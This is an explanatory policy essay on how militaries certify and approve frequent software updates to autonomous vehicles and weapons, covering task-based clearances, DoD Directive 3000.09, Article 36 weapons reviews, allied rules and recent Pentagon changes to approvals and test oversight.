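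*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026), partly funded by ACE, tested a system to help pilots divide their attention. The pilots did other combat tasks during live manoeuvres while the experiment simulated an autonomous agent in control. With the system, their trust and task performance rose and their mental workload fell. The better performance is encouraging, but higher trust is good only if the pilots had trusted the agent too little before.

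The number of interventions is just as ambiguous. The X-62A's safety pilots never disengaged the AI in its dogfights, possibly because the agents flew well or because the pilots relied on the aircraft's automatic protections.

In 2023, the Pentagon set up a centre for measuring calibrated trust. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* that, as part of that effort, an Army laboratory was assigned to develop test standards for AI-enabled weapons. Later in 2025, the Department of Defense still described its measures of how people and autonomous systems work together as "not yet comprehensive or mature". In the wider field, recent reviews cited in *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) found no consensus on how to measure appropriate reliance over repeated use, which programs with frequent releases need to do.

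### Approving one task at a time

Task-based certification gives operators clearer guidance on when to rely on the vehicle. Officials approve a release for named tasks under named conditions, much as an army might let a trainee driver join daytime convoys before driving alone at night. The idea is at least a decade old. Edmonson, Chaki and colleagues (2016) worked on the training and "licensure" of autonomous systems for the Air Force Research Laboratory.

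In its autonomy guidebook, the Department of Defense recommends breaking each task into smaller ones and testing those in realistic scenarios against measures such as accuracy, time and safety. Officials can approve more tasks as the system matures and withhold approval where the evidence is too weak. A program that updates its software every few weeks also needs a rule for withdrawing approvals.

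The comparison with a trainee has limits. *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*, a dissertation on naval aviation, explains that a commanding officer who qualifies a pilot trusts that pilot's judgement in unusual situations. A person who has driven safely in rain will probably slow down in fog without a separate lesson. A learned detector may fail in fog without indicating uncertainty, so its approval should cover only conditions that testers have examined. An update can also replace the vehicle's detector overnight, whereas a trainee's eyes stay the same.

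### What release 4.8 does to each clearance

Suppose the supply vehicle is cleared under release 4.7 for daytime convoys, provided that an operator takes over at water crossings. It is not cleared for off-road night driving, where the standard is at most one failed run in 20. Release 4.8 replaces the detector that both tasks depend on, so the team suspends the convoy clearance until it has checked the old evidence and run new tests.

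| Task and conditions | Release 4.7 | Tests of release 4.8 | Decision on release 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daytime convoy, firm or damp roads | Clearance, with takeover at water crossings | No new errors in replayed scenes, simulation or track runs; one of 20 crossings failed | Restore the clearance and keep the takeover rule |
| Daytime convoy, dusty roads | Clearance on the same terms | Hard braking behind other trucks | Withdraw the clearance |
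| Night driving off road | No clearance; 6 of 40 runs failed | 2 of 40 runs failed | Continue to withhold clearance |

The update was meant for night driving, but its only effect on the clearances is to remove one. Two failures in 40 runs is exactly one in 20, but the 95% upper limit on the true failure rate is about 15%. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate meets the standard, the team would need no more than two failures in 124 runs, so the next 84 would all have to succeed.

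The takeover rule remains for water crossings because one failure in 20 is too many when the vehicle could be swept away. Operators may therefore be right to keep taking over there, even though most of their takeovers will be unnecessary. A later release can restore the clearance for dust only after operators change their habit in those conditions or the team removes the fault.

Clearances can also change without a software update. A near miss on a damp road would be a reason to suspend the convoy clearance while the team investigates. Further successful night runs could justify a new clearance for the same software. The control station should show the current clearances and warn the operator when conditions no longer match them, because soldiers will not reliably remember a list that changes every few weeks.

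### Objections and replies

The Department of Defense acknowledges that scoring can be subjective, especially for tasks that involve complex decisions. Two examiners may agree that the vehicle stopped within 6 metres but disagree about whether it passed a group of civilians cautiously enough. The team can reduce this subjectivity by defining failure before the tests and having several examiners score the same recordings without knowing which release they are watching. It can also compare the vehicle with human drivers on the same route. But the department notes that some human standards also need expert interpretation, so examiners should report their disagreements, not just an average score.

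Tasks also interact. A convoy that leaves in the afternoon and loses two hours to a breakdown may finish in the dark, perhaps after leaving the road to avoid a crater, and the vehicle's original clearance would no longer apply. Testing every combination is impractical, since even 10 tasks make 45 pairs. The team can treat common combinations as separate tasks and test the handover between them. It also needs a plan for when a delayed convoy is still driving at dusk, such as putting a driver in the cab. The department also recommends testing whole missions, which may reveal combinations nobody thought to list.

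Retraining is the most practical objection. With a release every two weeks and a two-hour lesson each time, an operator would spend 52 hours a year learning about updates. But most releases should not need a lesson, because they do not change what the operator sees or has to do. If six of the 26 releases needed two hours and the others a five-minute notice, the total would be about 14 hours. A short simulator test that includes the new errors could show which operators need the full lesson.

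The team could also save changes in driving behaviour for a few larger releases and send security repairs immediately. Crews would have fewer changes to learn, but each would be bigger, and crews would wait longer for improvements. If a fault is dangerous, the team shouldn't hold back the repair to keep the vehicle's behaviour familiar. It can limit the vehicle to tasks the fault doesn't affect, or release the repair and make each crew pass the simulator test before using the vehicle again.

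## Who approves an update, and on what authority

Whether the army may use the release at all is a separate decision from clearing the supply vehicle for particular tasks. In the United States, several officials each accept one kind of risk in a new release, and no single official is responsible for all of it. Armed systems need the most signatures. A hypothetical example is an uncrewed boat that guards a naval base. An operator can switch it to a mode in which it picks out and fires at explosive drone boats approaching the harbour, while the operator watches and can stop it.

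### Six decisions about one release

| Decision | Who makes it | Main evidence | What reopens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber authorization | Authorizing official | Component lists, scans, attack tests | A new connection or component, or a serious flaw |
| Safety risk acceptance | Program manager for low and medium risks, program executive officer for serious ones, the service's acquisition chief for high ones | Hazard analysis, safety tests | A new hazard, or a safeguard that no longer works as assumed |
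| Airworthiness (aircraft only) | The service's airworthiness authority | Design analysis, software evidence, flight tests | A change to the flight software, weight or flight limits |
| Operational test | The service's test agency reports; so does the Pentagon's test office, for selected programs | Realistic trials with trained operators | A change that could alter performance in operations |
| Legal weapons review | Lawyers for the service that buys the weapon | Intended use, effects, test results | A modification to the weapon |
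| Senior review of autonomous weapons | Three senior Pentagon officials | Design, tests, training, legal review | A change that takes the weapon outside its earlier approval or exemption |

Operational testing produces a report but does not authorize fielding, so an acquisition official can still field a weapon after a bad report. Under the Department of Defense instruction *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), each service's own test agency plans and runs the trials. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, chooses which programs to oversee and reports on them independently. By law, a major program generally cannot enter full production until DOT&E has reported, but a later software release is not a production decision. Frequent updates make it likely that testers will rely on outdated data, so the instruction requires a way to recheck data they have already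 accepted from earlier trials when later software changes may have affected it.

The boat needs four of these decisions, because it is not an aircraft and is exempt from the senior review. If each office takes 10 working days and they work one after another, the approvals take eight weeks, and a team with a two-week cycle will have finished four more releases. Working entirely in parallel would cut the wait to two weeks, but the lawyers first need the testers' results to judge whether the boat can tell a drone boat from a fishing boat.

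### Directive 3000.09 and the armed boat

*DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the current public text of the Department of Defense directive, requires the senior review. It does not cover unarmed platforms such as the supply vehicle. An autonomous weapon needs approval from the department's policy chief, its research chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development. It needs approval again before fielding, with the acquisition chief in place of the research chief.

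The boat is exempt from this review. The exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that attack equipment rather than people, when they defend an occupied base against attacks that leave little time to react or come in overwhelming numbers. Semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt.

Suppose release 3.2 retrains the boat's detector to recognise a new kind of low-lying drone boat. The boat still defends the harbour, so no senior official reviews the change. Release 3.3 alters one setting so the boat can hunt for drone boats along the open coast. This edit is far smaller, but it triggers the boat's first senior review because the new mission is no longer local defence of a base. A commander who sent the old release to hunt along the coast would need the same approval.

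A weapon that has already passed the review needs a new one if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those in the approval, so that it falls outside the approved scope. The Department of Defense sets no numerical threshold for "substantially", so the room for later updates depends largely on how officials worded the first approval. An approval to attack uncrewed boats within 5 kilometres of the harbour leaves less room than an approval to defend naval bases. A change in the degree of human supervision is not on the list, unless it counts as a change of algorithm.

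It is unclear who would notice that a release had made the review necessary. A working group of officials advises on whether a weapon needs the review, but only when a service or agency asks. Programs are supposed to document why a weapon is exempt, once before formal development and again before fielding, but they have no explicit duty to revisit the question at each later release. This timetable clearly comes from hardware programs. Formal development begins at a milestone or after a preliminary design review, and a fortnightly release has neither.

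The directive requires testers to check each change for degraded safety features and new operating states, even in exempt weapons. They must use automated tools where feasible, and DOT&E can direct further trials. The boat might have four states: patrolling, tracking, firing and returning. If an update let it go from tracking to firing without a pause for the operator to object, DOT&E could require a new operational test of the whole system.

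Retraining a detector does not always trigger this rule. In release 3.2 the boat has the same four states and moves between them for the same reasons, but it fires at different objects. Testers must also look for "other relevant changes", which should include the retraining if somebody recognises it as relevant. The services must also monitor for changes in the weapon or its surroundings that call for more tests. But the department wants fast updates as well. Before fielding, the senior officials must verify that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

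Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that officials can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The waiver removes the highest check but leaves the testing rules in place. A more basic problem is that outsiders know little about how the review works in practice. In 2019 a spokesperson said that no weapon had been required to undergo it. Breaking Defense pointed out that either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or any that did had received waivers. In 2023 it was still unclear whether any weapon had been through the process. Without known decisions, a program has no precedents for what "substantially differ" means.

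### An overdue revision

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It required an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. No revised text appears to have become public by early December 2026, so the 2023 rules probably still apply.

The memorandum also directs agencies to ensure that no company can "materially modify" an AI system that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This matters for updates because a supplier could bypass every decision in the table by silently replacing a model. Someone will also have to decide which changes count as material.

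Congress may add its own rules. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Senate's draft defence bill would regulate autonomous weapons, while the less detailed House version would require the Pentagon to update its directive. The new rules may not pass. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

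The definitions are awkward partly because many people misread the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" to mean that a human approves each shot. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a human has to assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously. Targeting doctrine is moving further toward autonomy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an April 2026 revision that envisions systems in which AI "initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If both statements are right, the doctrine describes future systems, and some of them may arrive as updates to weapons already in service.

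### Does retraining create a new weapon?

Lawyers face the same problem under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, and reviews weapons under its own rules. Directive 3000.09 expressly extends those reviews to modifications of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

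Article 36 does not define "new". The International Committee of the Red Cross's 2006 guide to weapons reviews counts a weapon as new if a state modifies it after an earlier review. On that reading, a retrained detector could need a new review. The case for one is stronger for a detector than for most parts, because the law requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, and the boat uses its detector to do much of this. The lawyers who approved release 3.1 relied on tests of detector weights that the boat no longer uses.

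The opposite view is that retraining usually helps a weapon do the same job better, and a better version of an approved weapon is not a new weapon. Requiring legal review of every new set of weights might also do harm, because a team could put off a correction that would spare civilians. Commanders must obey the law in each attack, whichever release the boat is running.

Neither answer works for every update. Suppose the old detector found 95% of drone boats and mistook five fishing boats in 1,000 for drone boats. The new one finds 98% but mistakes 20 fishing boats in 1,000. It defends the harbour better but is four times as likely to mark a fishing boat as a target. A lawyer should see that result, whatever the team calls the update. If the new detector had instead mistaken fewer fishing boats, and the targets, waters and level of supervision had stayed the same, a full review would add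 little.

The lawyers could therefore agree on limits in advance, including a maximum rate of mistakes about civilian boats in each condition. The pipeline would report the rates for every release, and any release outside the limits would go back to the lawyers. This is fast enough for a two-week cycle, but it gives testers much influence over a legal decision, because a test set with too few fishing boats would let a dangerous release through. It also works only if the weights are fixed between releases, because the lawyers would have no stable version to review if the weapon kept learning during operations.

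### British, European and NATO rules

Britain has ratified the protocol, and military lawyers at a Ministry of Defence centre carry out the Article 36 reviews. *JSP 936* (2024), the ministry's directive on dependable AI, contains Britain's main rules on military AI. It covers everything from office software to weapons, so it would apply to a British version of the supply vehicle's learned detector, even though the vehicle is unarmed. Each major defence organisation has a senior officer responsible for its use of AI, and teams must assess ethical as well as technical risks throughout a system's life. *JSP 936* covers many more systems than the American directive, which concentrates on whether a particular weapon needs approval from the top of the department. But the British approach depends more on officers inside the organisations that want to use the systems.

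British military aviation has a more independent check. After the Nimrod inquiry, the government set up the Military Aviation Authority in 2010 to regulate airworthiness separately from the people who buy and fly the aircraft. It also oversees military uncrewed aircraft.

In the rest of Europe, work on "software-defined defence" is further ahead on engineering than on approval. The term comes from a joint paper by the German defence ministry and three industry associations. Sofia and colleagues describe a "lifecycle paradox": governments buy platforms over decades, while patches arrive over weeks or months and AI models may change within hours. They list the logic that enforces rules of engagement among the things engineers could change without touching the hardware. A pipeline might handle a change to that logic as a change of settings, but a commander and a lawyer would want to see it.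 Funding is also moving faster than certification. A €115 million EU fund aims to award grants within four months and get technology to forces in one to three years, while demonstrations of incremental certification are still only planned.

A national government, rather than a European regulator, would approve the boat, because the EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes. NATO's AI strategy commits allies to principles such as lawfulness, traceability and reliability, and NATO publishes technical standards, including airworthiness requirements for larger uncrewed aircraft, but each ally decides whether to accept a release.

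Allies can share evidence more easily than conclusions. If Britain bought the boat, its testers could reuse American data on the detector after checking that British waters and fishing boats are similar to those in the American tests. Its lawyers would still have to decide for themselves, because the two countries have not ratified all the same treaties.

### Counting delay as a risk

The clearest recent attempt to speed up approvals concerns counter-drone systems. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, in a memo dated 28 September 2026, targeted delays in radio-frequency approval and arduous safety reviews. He also ordered a single process to cut the time for an authorization to operate from months to days or weeks for tested systems. Unauthorised drones had been flying over American bases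 in growing numbers, and Hegseth wrote that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection against them.

According to ExecutiveGov and the department's announcement, republished as The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the memo made these changes:

- A service may not repeat a safety review of the same system, configuration and use case unless "a material change creates a new risk".
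- Officials must use relevant approvals and test data from other parts of the government.
- When tests support a finding of low or manageable risk, officials issue interim or time-limited approvals while the paperwork continues.
- Lawyers should generally finish a weapons review within 10 days of receiving the information they need.
- Anyone who refuses a request must explain why in writing, and if an official does not act within 30 days, the requester notifies Hegseth's office.

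The existing rules on using counter-drone systems did not change.

Much of this is sensible. A second safety review of an identical system in an identical role wastes time, and an interim approval with tight limits resembles a staged rollout. Delay can also do real harm. Suppose a base expects one damaging drone attack every 200 days, and a new release would stop half of them. Waiting 30 days for a review then costs, on average,

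30/200 × 0.5 = 0.075 attacks.

Suppose also that the release has a 5% chance of containing a fault that would bring down a friendly aircraft, and that the review would catch the fault four times in five. The review then prevents 0.04 crashes on average. Waiting is the worse choice if the attack would kill people and the crash would destroy a small drone, but the better one if the attack would damage a fence and the crash would bring down a crewed helicopter. Officials who ignore either figure will make bad decisions, so the memo is right to weigh delay.

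The rule on repeated safety reviews is harder to apply to software, because part of a safety review's purpose is to discover whether a change creates a new risk. A program could instead screen each release with a short set of questions, such as the nine that Marotta and colleagues propose, and send only doubtful cases to a full review. "Use case" also needs careful reading, because a jammer that is harmless at a desert base could interfere with airliners at a base beside a civil airport, even with the same software and settings.

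The memo also changes incentives. An official who refuses has to give a written reason, but the public descriptions mention no such duty for one who approves. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that a corrected copy dated 5 November also requires officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the counter-drone effort. The task force also coordinates the safety reviews and keeps the shared hazard assessments. Completed legal reviews now go to the department's general counsel through the task force's own legal adviser, since the correction removed the deputy general counsel named in the first version. Central records should prevent duplicated work, but an organisation whose job is to field systems quickly is a poor choice as the main judge of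 whether they are ready. Requiring an equally short written reason for each approval would restore some balance with little extra work.

Hegseth makes a similar case for speed in his plans for autonomous weapons. He argues that the lesson of Ukraine is the need for a system built to adapt, and proposes a command that would "fuse procurement with operations" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command's organisers wrote that competitions, exercises and combat performance would determine which systems grow and which they cut, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Such results are better evidence of a weapon's usefulness than a document declaring it ready, but they are weak evidence about rare failures, and combat results arrive only after the weapon is in use. The command is due by October 2027, but Defense Daily's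 *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports doubts about its support in Congress.

### A smaller test office

In May 2025, Hegseth cut DOT&E from 94 staff to 46, leaving 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. He cited an internal review that found redundant work not required by law, and the department expected to save more than $300 million a year. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, warned that such a small office might struggle to oversee important programs.

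The agencies that run the trials belong to the services that want the weapons, so DOT&E's supervision matters even if, as defenders of the cut can argue, the cut removed no tests. DOT&E publicly reported that F-35 updates were damaging functions that had worked before. With half the staff, each person must also cover twice as many programs, unless the office drops some from its oversight list. The cut affects autonomous weapons directly, because under Directive 3000.09 the extra trials for a new operating state take place "as directed by" DOT&E. If nobody there has time to examine release 3.3, the office might not direct any extra trials for it.

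No public figures appear to show whether more faults have reached units since the cut. The number of critical reports would be a misleading measure, because it would fall if weapons improved or if fewer people looked for problems. A better measure would be the share of serious faults found in the field that an operational test should have caught. Collecting that data would take years and require programs to record faults consistently.

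The limited evidence on the department's wider capacity to check AI is discouraging. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a Government Accountability Office survey of officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and 10 projects cannot represent the full set. The auditors also found that the division that helps teach the department's responsible-AI guidelines had filled three of its 10 authorised posts as of February 2026 and was unlikely to fill the rest.
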